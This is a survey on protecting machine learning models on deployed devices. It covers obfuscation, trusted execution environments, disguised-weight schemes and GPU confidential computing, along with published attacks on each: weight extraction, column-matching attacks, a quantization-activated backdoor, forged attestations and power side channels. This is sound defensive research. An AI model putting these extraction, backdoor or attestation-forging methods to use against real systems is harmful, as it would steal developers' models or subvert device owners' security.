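# Software and hardware defences for machine learning models on deployed devices

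## What a shipped model exposes and where a defence can sit

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on *weights*, numbers that a training process has adjusted until the program gives good answers on example data. Developers long kept such models in data centres, and a phone or camera sent its data over a network and got an answer back. Many products now run the model themselves, so phones can tell speakers apart in a recording, and cars can detect pedestrians, without sending anything to a server. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) gives the main reasons for this change as privacy, power consumption, response time and the volume of data that some sensors produce.

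A *deployed model* is a trained neural network stored and run on a device outside its developer's control, such as a camera on a pole. Unlike a server in a data centre, the camera has no locked rack or staff watching its network, so the developer has to assume that some people who hold the device will take their time studying it. They may copy the model, corrupt it, or look for inputs that mislead it. Defences against these attacks use software, circuits in the chip, or often both.

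### One inference, from lens to alarm

Axis, which makes network cameras, lets outside developers load recognition models onto its products. Suppose a company writes an application that recognises vehicles at a gate and installs it on a camera with no internet connection. Each run of the model on a new picture is an *inference*, and an attacker might interfere at several stages of it.

What an attacker can do depends on their access. An attacker with *inputs only* can show things to the camera and perhaps watch how the device reacts. An attacker may instead have *another program on the device*, running with ordinary permissions. *Control of the operating system* lets the attacker read and change nearly everything that ordinary software can reach. *Physical possession* also lets the attacker use measuring instruments and probes, and gives them more time.

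To run inference, the application takes frames from the camera through a video capture interface named VDO, as Axis' *Run computer vision models inside ACAP applications* explains. It then typically resizes each frame and rescales its colours to the form the model expects. An attacker who controls only the input can try an *adversarial example*, an input altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for models on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider control of the input a demanding assumption, because the phone's owner normally decides what the phone sees. A camera over a gate is more exposed, since any passing driver can hold something up to it. Attackers who can alter the application can also tamper with its code for resizing, rotation or colour, which researchers have done in Android apps to degrade models' results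 without changing the models themselves.

The model reaches the camera as a file inside the application package. Axis tells developers targeting its ARTPEC-8 chip to train the model, quantize it and export it as a .tflite file. *Quantization* means storing the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. A common scheme replaces each weight *w* with a whole number *q* between −128 and 127, chosen so that *w* ≈ *s* × *q*, where *s* is a scale shared by many weights. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.42 becomes 42 and takes 8 bits instead of the usual 32. The ARTPEC-8 works best when all the weights in an array share one scale.

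Anyone who obtains the application package, or buys a camera and gains access to its storage, can search for the model file. Huang and colleagues report that early extraction tools did little more than unpack Android apps and search for file extensions such as .tflite. A thief saves the cost of training a model and, as Isakov and colleagues point out, can also find adversarial examples much more easily with the model in hand. An attacker who can also put an edited file back on the device can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. In one attack that Huang and colleagues describe, the backdoor is inactive in the full-precision model and becomes active only after conversion to 8-bit integers, so a developer who tests the model before quantizing it sees nothing wrong.

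The next part is the *runtime*, the software that loads the file, reserves memory and hands each operation to a processor. On these cameras, its interface is called Larod. Even if the developer has encrypted the file, a conventional runtime needs the unencrypted weights to compute. An attacker who controls the operating system can copy the weights from memory once they are decrypted, and several research tools do this on Android.

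During inference, the weights and intermediate results sit in the device's memory chips. Another program on the device may be able to use Rowhammer, an effect in which repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in nearby rows, to corrupt them without permission to access them. An attacker who has the device can probe the wires between memory and processor and record the model as it loads. Encrypting the memory contents prevents the attacker from reading the model this way, but according to Isakov and colleagues, the order and timing of memory accesses can still reveal its architecture, meaning how many layers it has and how they connect.

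Most of the arithmetic happens in an *accelerator*, a processor specialised for neural-network calculations. Axis lists five chip families with accelerators, and they differ in the model formats and quantization they handle best, so a developer cannot assume that a protection tuned for one camera will run on another. Accelerators and other chips often depend on *firmware*, low-level software that runs a device's hardware and normally gets its updates from the device or chip maker. They also leak information through power use, electromagnetic signals or timing, which are called *side channels*. An attacker must be close to the device to measure power or electromagnetic signals, but can observe some timing leaks using only a program that shares the processor's cache, its small store of recently used data.

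The output, perhaps a vehicle type with a confidence score, opens the gate or raises an alarm. An attacker who can submit many inputs and see the outputs can train an imitation of the model on those pairs. An attacker who controls the operating system can simply replace the output after the model has computed it. Axis cameras can sign their video so that a viewer can detect changes made after the video left the camera, but the signature does not show that the model recognised the vehicle correctly.

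These levels of access cannot be ranked simply from easy to hard, partly because the difficulty depends on whose device is attacked. An attacker who buys a camera has physical possession at once and may then gain control of its operating system, but may only be able to supply inputs to someone else's camera. Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction for phones, where inspecting a model on one's own instrumented device is practical but reaching into another user's live session is much harder. An attacker who wants to copy a model usually needs only their own device, because every unit of a product tends to carry the same model. Attacks that require physical possession also vary widely in effort. Isakov and colleagues distinguish between taking measurements from close by, probing the circuit board, and opening the chip itself, which typically requires a specialised laboratory and often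 destroys the device.

Research has covered these threats unevenly. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025. Theft of the model or other intellectual property was the subject of about a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers. Roughly a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks, but the review found no defence papers on them. That last count depends on definitions, since Huang and colleagues hold that software that conceals a model also hinders adversarial attacks, because an attacker who cannot read the weights has less information to use. Either way, copying is likely to be the threat with the most evidence for comparing software and hardware defences.

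### What the camera can rely on

To check everything else, a device must assume that some of its hardware, keys and code are sound. Engineers call these the *root of trust*. In a white paper on its Edge Vault security platform, Axis (2026) places the starting point for these checks in the *boot ROM*, the first code a chip runs, fixed in silicon at manufacture. When the camera starts, the boot ROM verifies the signature on the bootloader, a small program that starts the operating system. Each later stage then undergoes the same check, up to the Linux kernel and the main file system, and the camera stops if any signature fails. This is the maker's own account of its product, though the design is common.

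The chain ends at the operating system. A recognition model that a customer installs later, inside an application, needs a check of its own.

Two further components can hold secrets while the camera runs. A *secure element* is a separate tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of the main processor that hardware isolates so that the main operating system cannot read or alter what runs there. Axis stores keys in its TEE, among other places. Researchers have also run whole models, or selected parts of them, inside TEEs on phones. ETSI's *The role of hardware in security of AI* (2022), a report from the European telecommunications standards body, identified no TEE that covered specialised accelerators, but by 2026 Huang and colleagues had listed several research designs that extend the protection to them.

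### Who can change a protection after sale

Defences fall into three kinds, depending on whether anyone can change the protection after the device leaves the factory, and who can. A *software defence* sits in the weights, model file, application, driver or operating system, and someone can install or replace it after sale. A *hardware defence* depends on circuits in the chip or memory, which nobody can add after manufacture. A *hybrid defence* is replaceable software that relies on a fixed hardware feature.

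ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) recommends one hybrid, decryption bound to hardware, so that only a machine with a designated accelerator can unlock the model. ETSI wrote the specification for data centres and edge computing sites, but lets makers of phones and embedded devices adapt it. The table applies the test to this protection and four others. *Obfuscation*, in the first row, means rewriting a model or program so that it still works but is hard to read or reuse.

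| Protection | Fixed at manufacture | What an update can replace, and who issues it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated model file | Nothing | The whole file; the application's developer | Software |
| Signed operating system checked at start-up | Boot ROM | The operating system; the device maker | Hybrid |
| Model running in a TEE | Isolation circuits | The code and model inside; parties the device maker authorises | Hybrid |
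| Decryption bound to one accelerator | The accelerator that the decryption depends on | The decryption software and the encrypted model; platform maker and model developer | Hybrid |
| Circuit redesigned to leak less through its power use | The whole circuit | Nothing | Hardware |

The software and hardware categories partly overlap. People often class the TEE as hardware, but it runs software, which can have bugs. ETSI warned in 2022 that running a program in a TEE does not fix the program's own vulnerabilities. An update can fix such bugs but cannot change the isolation circuits, although part of a processor's behaviour may depend on microcode, internal instructions that some chip makers do update.

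A hardware defence can depend on a software setting. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits, which fixed circuits use to detect and correct a limited number of bit flips. On some server graphics processors, an administrator can switch ECC on or off through the driver, but no driver can add it to a chip that lacks it.

Who can make the change matters as much in practice. On the gate camera, the application's developer can send out new weights or a better-concealed model file, but Axis controls the operating system. The camera rejects any upgrade that lacks Axis's signature, and a custom test version needs approval from both the owner and Axis and runs only on the one approved device. A developer who finds a weakness in the camera's system software therefore has to wait for Axis to fix it, even though the fix is only software. If the weakness is in the boot ROM, Axis cannot rewrite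 that code either.

### The usual claim

A common rule of thumb for choosing between software and hardware defences is that software is flexible and easy to distribute, while hardware is stronger and more efficient. ETSI's 2022 report supports parts of this rule. It says that software is relatively easy to patch but hardware may not be, and that isolation by the processor is more secure than isolation by the operating system's kernel. It also says that dedicated encryption circuits let designers improve performance separately from the rest of the system. However, it describes hardware mitigations as often only partial, so "stronger" needs a more precise definition. The rule's claims about strength, efficiency and ease of change each need a separate test.

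A defence's strength can be judged only against an attacker with a stated aim and level of access. Obfuscating a model file may hinder someone who searches the application package but do little against someone who reads memory during inference. A TEE is designed to resist an attacker who controls the operating system, but that does not show whether it also resists one with a power probe. Software and hardware defences should be compared against the same attacker, and by whether each stops the attack or only makes it slower and more expensive.

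Runtime overhead is the time, memory and energy that a protection uses on the device, along with any accuracy the model loses. A single total can obscure which of these are affected. Huang and colleagues find that obfuscation usually adds little delay but increases memory use and application size, while TEEs strain a small reserve of protected memory and add traffic between the protected and ordinary parts of the processor. The effect of a delay also depends on whether it occurs at start-up or at every inference. A slow start matters little for a camera that runs for months, but a phone user who opens an app ten times a day will notice it.

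How easily a defence can be changed depends on who can issue a fix, how many devices the fix can reach, and whether some devices need new parts. *A Retrospective and Futurespective of Rowhammer Attacks and Defenses on DRAM* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes software defences as protection for existing systems and hardware defences as protection for newer memory. Defences built into circuits cannot be *retrofitted*, meaning added to devices already manufactured.

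A defence that is easy to distribute may still be difficult to develop. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) observes that defences against physical side channels may require redesigned hardware, whereas quantization can weaken some attacks that reconstruct private training data from gradients, the correction signals computed during training. Quantization needs no new chip, but engineers have to tune it to each deployment or the model loses too much of its usefulness.

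## Keeping a model from being copied, by software concealment or hardware isolation

Encrypting the model file is the simplest protection against copying, but the app must decrypt the weights to run the model, and an attacker who controls the operating system can then copy them from memory. The decryption key also has to reach the device somehow. Cryptographic methods can compute directly on encrypted data, but they slow inference considerably, particularly on phones (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *TZ-LLM*).

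Many developers do not take even this step. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Sun and colleagues searched 46,753 popular apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning. Of these, 41% shipped their models without any protection, and the researchers extracted models from 66% of the apps that did protect them. More recently, Huang and colleagues reported that THEMIS, a tool that writes proof of ownership into the models of finished apps, worked on 327 of 403 AI apps from Google Play, or 81%. THEMIS has to find the model, open it and change its weights, so the developers of those 327 apps had evidently not prevented any of this, although some may have used weak protection that the tool got past.

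No defence can stop every kind of copying, because a device's owner who can use the model can always train an imitation on its answers. Researchers call this a *black-box* attack. In a *white-box* attack, the thief reads the model's weights. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues describe black-box attacks as slower and less accurate than white-box attacks, and aim to leave the thief with no better option. Several of the studies below measure protection by letting an attacker build a *surrogate*, a working imitation of the stolen model, and comparing it with one built from the model's answers alone.

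### Concealing the model in software

A .tflite file contains the weights and a graph of *operators*, the mathematical steps the model performs, such as convolution. ModelObfuscator, a research tool, disguises both. It replaces the operators' names with random strings, hides the weights from anyone reading the file, and adds false connections and extra layers that have no effect on the result. It also generates a matching software library so that the app can still run the model. Huang and colleagues report that ModelObfuscator adds about 1% to the delay, about 20% to memory use and between 3.2 and 59.8 MB to the app's size.

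The app has to undo this disguise during inference. Even when an operator's name is a random string, the library must find the function that runs it, and that function must assemble the real weights. In *DynaMO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that observes these functions while the app runs. It extracted 98.76% of the weights and distinguished decoy operators from real ones 99.89% of the time. False connections gave the least protection because they take no part in the calculation, so anyone who follows the data can ignore them. Another scheme on the MindSpore platform restores the correct calculation only when the app supplies an extra input. Every copy of the app must supply that input, so an attacker can find it there.

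The same researchers responded by designing DynaMO, which never restores the original weights. Suppose one step of a model multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies the result by 5. Changing these numbers to 6 and 2.5 leaves the final answer the same, but neither the original weights nor the original intermediate result ever appears. DynaMO applies similar linear changes to randomly chosen groups of operators. Zhou and colleagues call the overhead negligible, but that seems to describe time better than memory, since Huang and colleagues report a 28.1% increase in memory use. With DynaMO, the rate of weight extraction fell from 98.76% to 52.52%.

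That is a large improvement, but the attack still extracted about half of the weights. A thief can use partial weights as a starting point and train the rest with a little data, so halving the extraction rate does not necessarily halve the value of the stolen weights. Simple scaling, such as doubling every weight in an array, also leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged, a weakness that attacks on other schemes have exploited.

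CustomDLCoder removes the model file. It turns the model into C or C++ code that performs the same calculation, and the developer compiles this code into the app, so a search for model file extensions finds nothing. The compiled program must still contain the weights and operations, because the processor uses them to run the model. Other researchers have built REDLC, a tool that recovers retrainable models from programs produced by a different model compiler, TVM. This suggests that compilation alone is a modest barrier, although it doesn't prove that CustomDLCoder's output is equally easy to reverse. According to Huang and colleagues, CustomDLCoder's main drawback is that the developer has to generate and ship native code, meaning code compiled for particular processors.

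MMGuard binds the model to one app. It rewrites the model so that its packed weights unpack correctly only with a key that the app derives from its own signature and its owner's. In another app, the key is wrong and the predictions become useless. The app also checks a fingerprint of the model at start-up and stops if anyone has altered it, which gives some protection against tampering. Huang and colleagues report that these checks lengthen start-up by 50 to 69%, or 449 milliseconds on average. MMGuard's automatic process succeeded on 37 of 43 apps and failed mainly on models or operators that it did not support.

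The main weakness of this binding is that the key generation and checks run on the attacker's device. An attacker who can modify the app can try to remove the checks, and one who can watch it run can look for the weights after the correct key has unpacked them. MMGuard is therefore most useful against a thief who wants to copy a model into another app with little effort.

All four methods protect much better against someone who searches files than against someone who studies a running app. They also do not suit every device. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey of machine learning on microcontrollers, the very small computers inside sensors and appliances. The survey found obfuscation too demanding for these computers but described hardware protections such as secure boot as still workable.

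Circuits can also conceal a model. Mohseni and colleagues proposed a chip whose logic stores the filters of the model's first layer in an altered form. Huang and colleagues report that the model's accuracy with the wrong key was between 1.0 and 9.5%. The design needs specialised hardware, so it can't be added to existing devices.

### Proving ownership after a theft

A *watermark* helps a developer prove that a suspected copy came from their model. The developer adjusts some weights so that the model gives unusual answers to a few secret inputs, and later tries those inputs on the suspected copy. Watermarking needs no special hardware and adds nothing to the device that must be kept secret.

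THEMIS can add a watermark to a model after it has been converted for phones, even though such models normally cannot be trained further. In the tests Huang and colleagues describe, it succeeded more than 80% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by as much as 12.76% when the developer had no labelled data. A thief may also spoil the watermark as evidence by converting the model to another format, or by putting it behind an app that changes its inputs and outputs.

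Developers can use the same technique to check that a device is running a legitimate model. *Efficient Attestation Framework for Billion-scale On-device LLMs* (2025) describes watermarks in the internal signals of large language models. A TEE on the device verifies the watermarks during use. The method is meant to detect substituted or forged models rather than to stop copying. Proof-of-concept tests used the Llama, Qwen and Phi model families.

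### Running the whole model inside a TEE

A TEE protects the weights at the point where software concealment fails, by making them readable only in memory that the main operating system cannot reach. On many phones the TEE is TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides the device into a *normal world* for apps and the main operating system and a *secure world* for trusted programs. The simplest design puts the whole model in the secure world.

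Running a large model inside TrustZone is hard because TrustZone systems were built for small programs. Wang, Shi and colleagues give the example of Llama-3-8B, a language model whose weights take up about 8 GB even at 8 bits each. Few phones have more than 24 GB of memory, so permanently reserving 8 GB would leave too little for other apps. Reserving the memory only when needed causes a long wait, partly because TrustZone requires one continuous block and the operating system has to move other data out of the way. In a simple version of the design, preparation took 11.6 seconds. Processing a prompt of 512 *tokens*, or word fragments, then took another 164 seconds because the secure world could use only the main processor.

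TZ-LLM, the system that Wang, Shi and colleagues built, reduces both delays:

1. The device stores the weights in encrypted form. The model's key is also encrypted, under a second key that the hardware protects, and only the TEE's operating system can unlock it.
2. When a request arrives, the normal world hands over some memory and loads the first encrypted weights into it. The secure world then closes that memory to the normal world and decrypts the weights.
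3. While the model works through its first layers, the system loads and decrypts the weights for later ones. It can do this because a language model normally uses its weights in a fixed order.
4. The secure world takes over the device's accelerator, a neural processing unit (NPU), for each protected calculation and then gives it back. The main operating system still decides when each job runs, but a small driver in the TEE checks that nobody has forged, repeated or reordered the jobs.
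5. After the answer, the system can keep the weights of the early layers in secure memory for the next request. It releases the others as apps need the space.

TZ-LLM was tested on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small single-board computer with a Rockchip RK3588 processor and 16 GB of memory, using four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights. Across three sets of realistic tasks, the first token took 5.2 to 28.3% longer than in an unprotected system that also loaded its weights from storage, and the rest of the text was generated 1.3 to 4.9% more slowly. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, the overhead on the first token was much higher, at up to 8.5 times. For long prompts it fell to between 13.0 and 18.9%, because the accelerator was busy for long enough to hide the loading time. Users would therefore notice the delay much more in an app they open for short questions than in one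 that summarises documents, unless the device kept some of the weights in secure memory.

TZ-LLM also slows other apps, but only while the model is processing a prompt. Moving the apps' data to make room for the model lowered scores on Geekbench, a standard test of processor speed, by up to 6.7%.

TZ-LLM's threat model excludes physical attacks on memory because TrustZone does not encrypt it. This exclusion is important because a thief can buy the device. The threat model also excludes side-channel attacks and attacks that only stop the model from working. Software in the normal world can still observe the sizes of the model's arrays and how long its calculations take, which may reveal the architecture but not the weights. TZ-LLM also relies on secure boot, so a flaw in the boot ROM could undermine it.

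*TZ-LLM* needs no new chip on a device with suitable hardware. However, it adds about 100 lines of code to the TEE's operating system and 364 to the Linux kernel, so an ordinary app developer could not install it and the device maker would have to adopt it.

Researchers disagree about how best to provide protected memory. *FlexServe* (2026) manages it in small pages instead of one continuous block. It produced the first token 10.05 times faster on average than a simple TrustZone design, and 2.44 times faster than one that overlapped loading with computation and used the NPU. Other apps kept 97.2% of their normal performance. *ASGARD* instead uses *virtualization*, in which a small trusted program divides the device between separate operating systems. It works on existing Armv8-A chips, can include their built-in accelerators in the protected environment and, according to its designers, adds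 almost no delay.

Virtualization may noticeably slow the rest of the device while adding little overhead to the protected model. *FlexServe* argues that a protected virtual machine needs memory for its own operating system and slows the device even when no model is running. When Wang, Shi and colleagues tested the kind of memory translation that such designs use, Geekbench scores dropped by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst.

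Published figures for running a whole model in a TEE vary widely. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports that it multiplies latency by 112, whereas TZ-LLM added at most 28.3% in its tests on realistic tasks against a comparable unprotected system. Much of the difference is probably because older designs did all the work on the main processor, while TZ-LLM gives the TEE control of the NPU, an accelerator. The objection that hardware isolation is too slow for large models therefore applies mostly to TEEs without accelerators.

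### Keeping only the sensitive parts inside

When the TEE cannot use an accelerator, designers can put part of the model inside it and leave the rest outside. DarkneTZ, an early example, profiles how much private information each layer holds and protects the most sensitive layers. But an attacker can read all the other layers, as Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Amulet*.

TensorShield selects what to protect more finely, by studying how the model's attention to different features changes to find the arrays of weights that matter most. It then weighs their importance against the delay of protecting them. Huang and colleagues report nearly the same protection as with the whole model inside the TEE, and inference up to 25.35 times faster than in earlier TEE systems. The developer has to profile the hardware before release, which took between 23 minutes and 1 hour 25 minutes. Because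 the selection depends on the delay on particular hardware, a company with many device types may have to repeat some of this work.

TEESlice separates the public and private parts of a model before training rather than after. The developer starts with a public model as a *backbone*, trains small private slices to work alongside it, and then removes unnecessary weights so that the slices fit in the TEE. During inference, the accelerator does the backbone's heavy calculations, while the TEE runs the slices, encrypts the data it sends out and verifies the results that come back. An attacker who copies everything outside the TEE gets mostly publicly available material.

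This makes the security of TEESlice easier to justify than that of a system that splits a finished model, where the exposed part has already been trained on the developer's private data. TEESlice is less flexible, however, because the developer has to change the model and train it for this arrangement. Wang, Shi and colleagues also object that TEESlice does not protect the whole model, since some of the weights remain outside the TEE.

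Protecting a very small part of a model can be enough to disable a copy. NNSplitter keeps 0.002% of the weights in trusted hardware, and accuracy without them falls to 10%. This shows that the remaining weights are useless as they stand, but it is weaker evidence of how much training a thief would need to repair them. A better test is to measure how well a surrogate performs after such training.

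### Disguising the weights for an untrusted accelerator

Another compromise is to let the accelerator work on disguised weights. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying an input *X* by an array of weights *W*. The TEE gives the accelerator an altered array, *W′*, and receives *XW′*. It then corrects this to *XW* and runs the model's lighter steps itself. The device's owner can see *W′* but, if the scheme works, cannot recover *W*.

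The correction must take much less computation than the original multiplication. Adding a different random number to every weight would hide the weights well, but the TEE would then have to multiply *X* by all those random numbers to remove their effect, which takes as much computation as the original multiplication. Most designers have therefore used simpler changes, such as shuffling the columns of *W* or multiplying each column by a secret number. If *W* has *n* rows and *n* columns and the input has *l* tokens, the full calculation needs roughly *n*²*l* multiplications, but undoing these changes takes only about *nl* operations. With *n* at 768, a typical size for a small language model, that is several hundred times fewer.

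*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a weakness that these schemes share. A column of weights can be thought of as an arrow. Multiplying the column (3, 4) by 2 gives (6, 8), a longer arrow with the same direction, and shuffling the columns does not change their directions either. Companies often build their models by *fine-tuning* a public one, which means training it further on private data, and this usually changes the directions very little. An attacker can therefore download the public model and match its columns with the disguised ones by direction.

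The ArrowMatch attack recovered the correct matches with over 98% accuracy. The attacker had access to everything outside the TEE but nothing inside it, and used less than 1% as much labelled data as the original training. The resulting surrogates performed on average 1.67 times as well as black-box imitations, compared with 1.70 times for surrogates from unprotected models, so by this measure the disguises gave almost no protection.

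The same researchers then designed ARROWCLOAK, which also changes the columns' directions. Each column *w* becomes *pw* + *qv*, where *p* and *q* are secret numbers that differ between columns and *v* is a secret column that they all share. With *p* = 2, *q* = 1 and *v* = (5, −3), for example, the column (3, 4) becomes (11, 5), which points in a different direction. The scheme then shuffles the columns. To correct the result, the TEE only has to multiply the input by *v*, which still takes little computation.

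Wang, Dong and colleagues timed the new scheme on a machine with Intel SGX, a TEE for Intel processors. Inference was 2.83 times faster than with the whole model inside the TEE, and the scheme added 46% to the latency of the same split without any disguise. Its protection against ArrowMatch was within about 10% of that from keeping the whole model inside. The redesign needed no new chips because it changed only the software that disguised and corrected the weights. The main advantage of a hybrid defence is that this software can be replaced if it fails.

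Attacks described in two preprints have since broken the replacement too. In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues showed in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that sharing the column *v* leaves a pattern across the whole array. Their attack estimates this pattern, removes it and then matches the arrows as before. It recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the matches in six tests, and the reconstructed classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs. The attack needed only the public model, its published architecture and the disguised weights, with no queries to the protected model.

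Liu and colleagues also criticised a theoretical argument for ARROWCLOAK's security. Its designers linked recovering the weights to *Learning with Errors*, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. To rely on that hardness, they needed to show that anyone who could break ARROWCLOAK could also solve Learning with Errors. According to Liu and colleagues, the designers showed only that ARROWCLOAK can be written in a similar form, which does not rule out an easier way to break it.

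Adding more secret columns helped only partly. With 512 secret columns instead of 64, the reconstructed model agreed with the original on 48.05% of inputs, down from 95.53%, but the attack still found 99.98% of the matches. Each extra column also increases the TEE's storage and computation, which reduces the saving that justified the design.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, September 2026) presents a broader attack called Collapse. The paper shows that several published schemes disguise weights by combining four operations: shuffling columns, scaling them, changing a few scattered weights, and adding a simple pattern that a small number of columns can generate. Collapse works on this whole family of schemes and extracted accurate surrogates from models protected by ARROWCLOAK, TSQP and LoRO. LoRO was published in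 2025, with a latency factor of only 1.49.

Many of these systems regularly change the secret disguise on their weights so that an attacker cannot collect much information about any one version. Collapse uses these changes by comparing several disguised versions of the same weights to separate what changes from what stays the same.

Zhou, Li and colleagues propose a scheme that also mixes columns with each other and alters the rows. In tests with BERT, ViT and two small Qwen models, it reduced the surrogates' accuracy to about the black-box level on average. They tested it only against the existing version of Collapse, not one adapted to the new defence, and do not claim that it is secure in general. ARROWCLOAK looked equally strong when its designers had tested it only against ArrowMatch.

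Amulet changes the weights more heavily, multiplying them by random arrays on both sides. It contacts the TEE only twice per inference, to disguise the input and restore the output. Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the disguised model reveals nothing about the original weights. Inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as without protection, but was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the TEE. Wang, Guan and colleagues describe in *SLIM* the same trade-off across the field, where schemes with security guarantees are slow and the fast ones are insecure. Given what happened to ARROWCLOAK's argument, independent researchers should check Amulet's proof before companies rely on it.

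The attacks by Wang, Dong, Liu, Zhou and their colleagues all use a public model as a reference, so they would not work in the same way against a model trained from scratch. Training from scratch is expensive, so few companies are likely to do it for an on-device language model. A company using one of the broken schemes can replace it with an update, but an attacker may already have saved the old disguised weights, which no update can take back. Easy replacement is therefore much more valuable for a defence against tampering, where the next version can restore a sound model, than for one that must keep a model secret for years.

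### Models on a customer's own server

A developer may also install its model on a server that the customer owns, for example in a hospital that does not want to send data elsewhere. Here the TEE can include a fast accelerator. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) support *confidential computing*, in which hardware protects data from the server's administrator while a program is using it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV provide similar protection for programs on the main processor. The server sends the developer an *attestation*, a signed statement about its hardware and software. The developer checks the signature and releases the model's decryption key only if the server appears to have the right protections.

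The delay is fairly small for language models. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, Zhu and colleagues found an overhead below 7% for most typical requests, and close to zero for large models and long inputs. Most of the overhead came from encrypting data as it moved between the main processor and the GPU. These results do not apply to phones or cameras, because comparable protection is largely limited to server hardware. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) cites this limited availability and the difficulty of securing accelerators as reasons many designers still split models between a TEE and an untrusted processor.

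Confidential computing is a weaker defence when the possible thief is the customer. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, a physical attack on servers with DDR5 memory. With equipment costing less than $1,000 and control of the operating system, they observed encrypted data moving between the processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems, including keys that sign attestations. They could then make a workload appear to be protected by Nvidia's confidential computing when it was not.

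A valid signature may therefore come from a server with no protection at all. If the developer's system accepts it and sends the decryption key, the customer can read the model without breaking into the GPU. Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks of this kind as outside the scope of their products' protections. The weakness comes partly from how the processor's circuits encrypt memory, which a software update cannot fully change. GPU confidential computing can still protect a model from a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator who has no physical access to the machine. The developer also needs to control who can physically reach the hardware if the customer owns the server and is willing to open it.

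The table compares these protections. Researchers measured their overhead on different devices and against different baselines, so the percentages cannot be used to rank them.

| Protection | Reported cost | Hardware needed | Who can change it | How someone may still copy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted model file | Decryption at loading, such as 0.9 seconds for 8 GB on TZ-LLM's test board | Nothing special | App developer | Reading memory after decryption |
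| ModelObfuscator | About 1% more delay, 20% more memory and a larger app | Nothing special | App developer | Observing the app as it runs |
| DynaMO | 28.1% more memory | Nothing special | App developer | Observing the app, which still yielded about half of the weights |
| CustomDLCoder | Native code to generate and ship | Nothing special | App developer | Analysing the compiled program |
| MMGuard | 449 milliseconds at start-up on average | Nothing special | App developer | Removing the checks or reading the unpacked weights |
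| THEMIS watermark | Up to 12.76% less accuracy without labelled data | Nothing special | Model developer | Any method, since it only helps to prove ownership |
| Whole model in a TEE (TZ-LLM) | First token 5.2 to 28.3% later than when loading without protection | TrustZone and an NPU that it can control | Device maker for the system; model developer for the weights | Physical attacks on memory |
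| Sensitive parts in a TEE (TensorShield, TEESlice) | Profiling before release for TensorShield; special training for TEESlice | TEE | Model developer, with the device maker's permission to use the TEE | Using what the exposed parts reveal |
| Disguised weights (ARROWCLOAK) | 0.46 times the latency of the same split without disguise | TEE and any accelerator | Whoever supplies the program in the TEE | The attacks published in August and September 2026 |
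| GPU confidential computing | Below 7% for most typical language-model requests on Hopper | Recent data-centre GPU and a processor with its own TEE | Chip makers for firmware; nobody for the circuits | Forging attestations after a physical attack |

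## Keeping weights from leaking through power and electromagnetic signals

A TEE can stop the main operating system from reading a model's weights, but the chip still has to calculate with them. Its power use and the electromagnetic field around it vary slightly with the numbers it processes. Someone who owns the device can record these signals and try to work out the weights, even if the model file is encrypted.

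*No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) lists successful attacks of this kind on small Arm processors, on an Nvidia Jetson (a small computer for running AI models outside data centres) and on an AMD accelerator with an encrypted design. It says that nobody has yet demonstrated one on a large language model running on such a device.

### Why power use depends on the weights

A chip holds each number as a row of bits in a small store called a register. Changing a bit takes much more energy than leaving it alone. Suppose a register holds 0 and then receives the product of an input, 3, and a secret weight. If the weight is 2, the product is 6, or 00000110 in binary, and two bits change. If the weight is 5, the product is 15, or 00001111. Four bits change, so the chip draws a little more power.

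The recording of one inference, called a *trace*, is usually too noisy to show such a small difference. An attacker therefore records many inferences on known inputs and looks for the guessed weight that best predicts the changes in power. In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019) tested this attack on a model that recognises handwritten digits, running on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. Attacks on the unprotected model succeeded with as few as 200 traces.

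Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) explain in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that this leakage comes from the ordinary behaviour of circuits, so a chip designer cannot simply remove it like a bug. Accelerators are somewhat harder targets than simple processors because they do many calculations at once, and an outsider often sees only the combined effect. Their operations also tend to take a fixed number of clock cycles, so timing reveals less. Lee and colleagues also describe attacks that do not require holding the device, because they read its power use through a software interface meant for monitoring it.

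### What the leakage test measures

Trying every known attack on a new design would take a long time, so researchers often start with a statistical test, Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA). They record one set of traces while the model processes the same input again and again, and another set while it processes random inputs. If the average signals differ at some moment, the signal at that moment depends on the data. A t-score measures how clear the difference is:

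*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*v*₁/*n*₁ + *v*₂/*n*₂)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average signals in the two sets, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are their variances (how widely the traces spread around the average), and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of traces. Researchers usually treat a score above 4.5 or below −4.5 as evidence of leakage.

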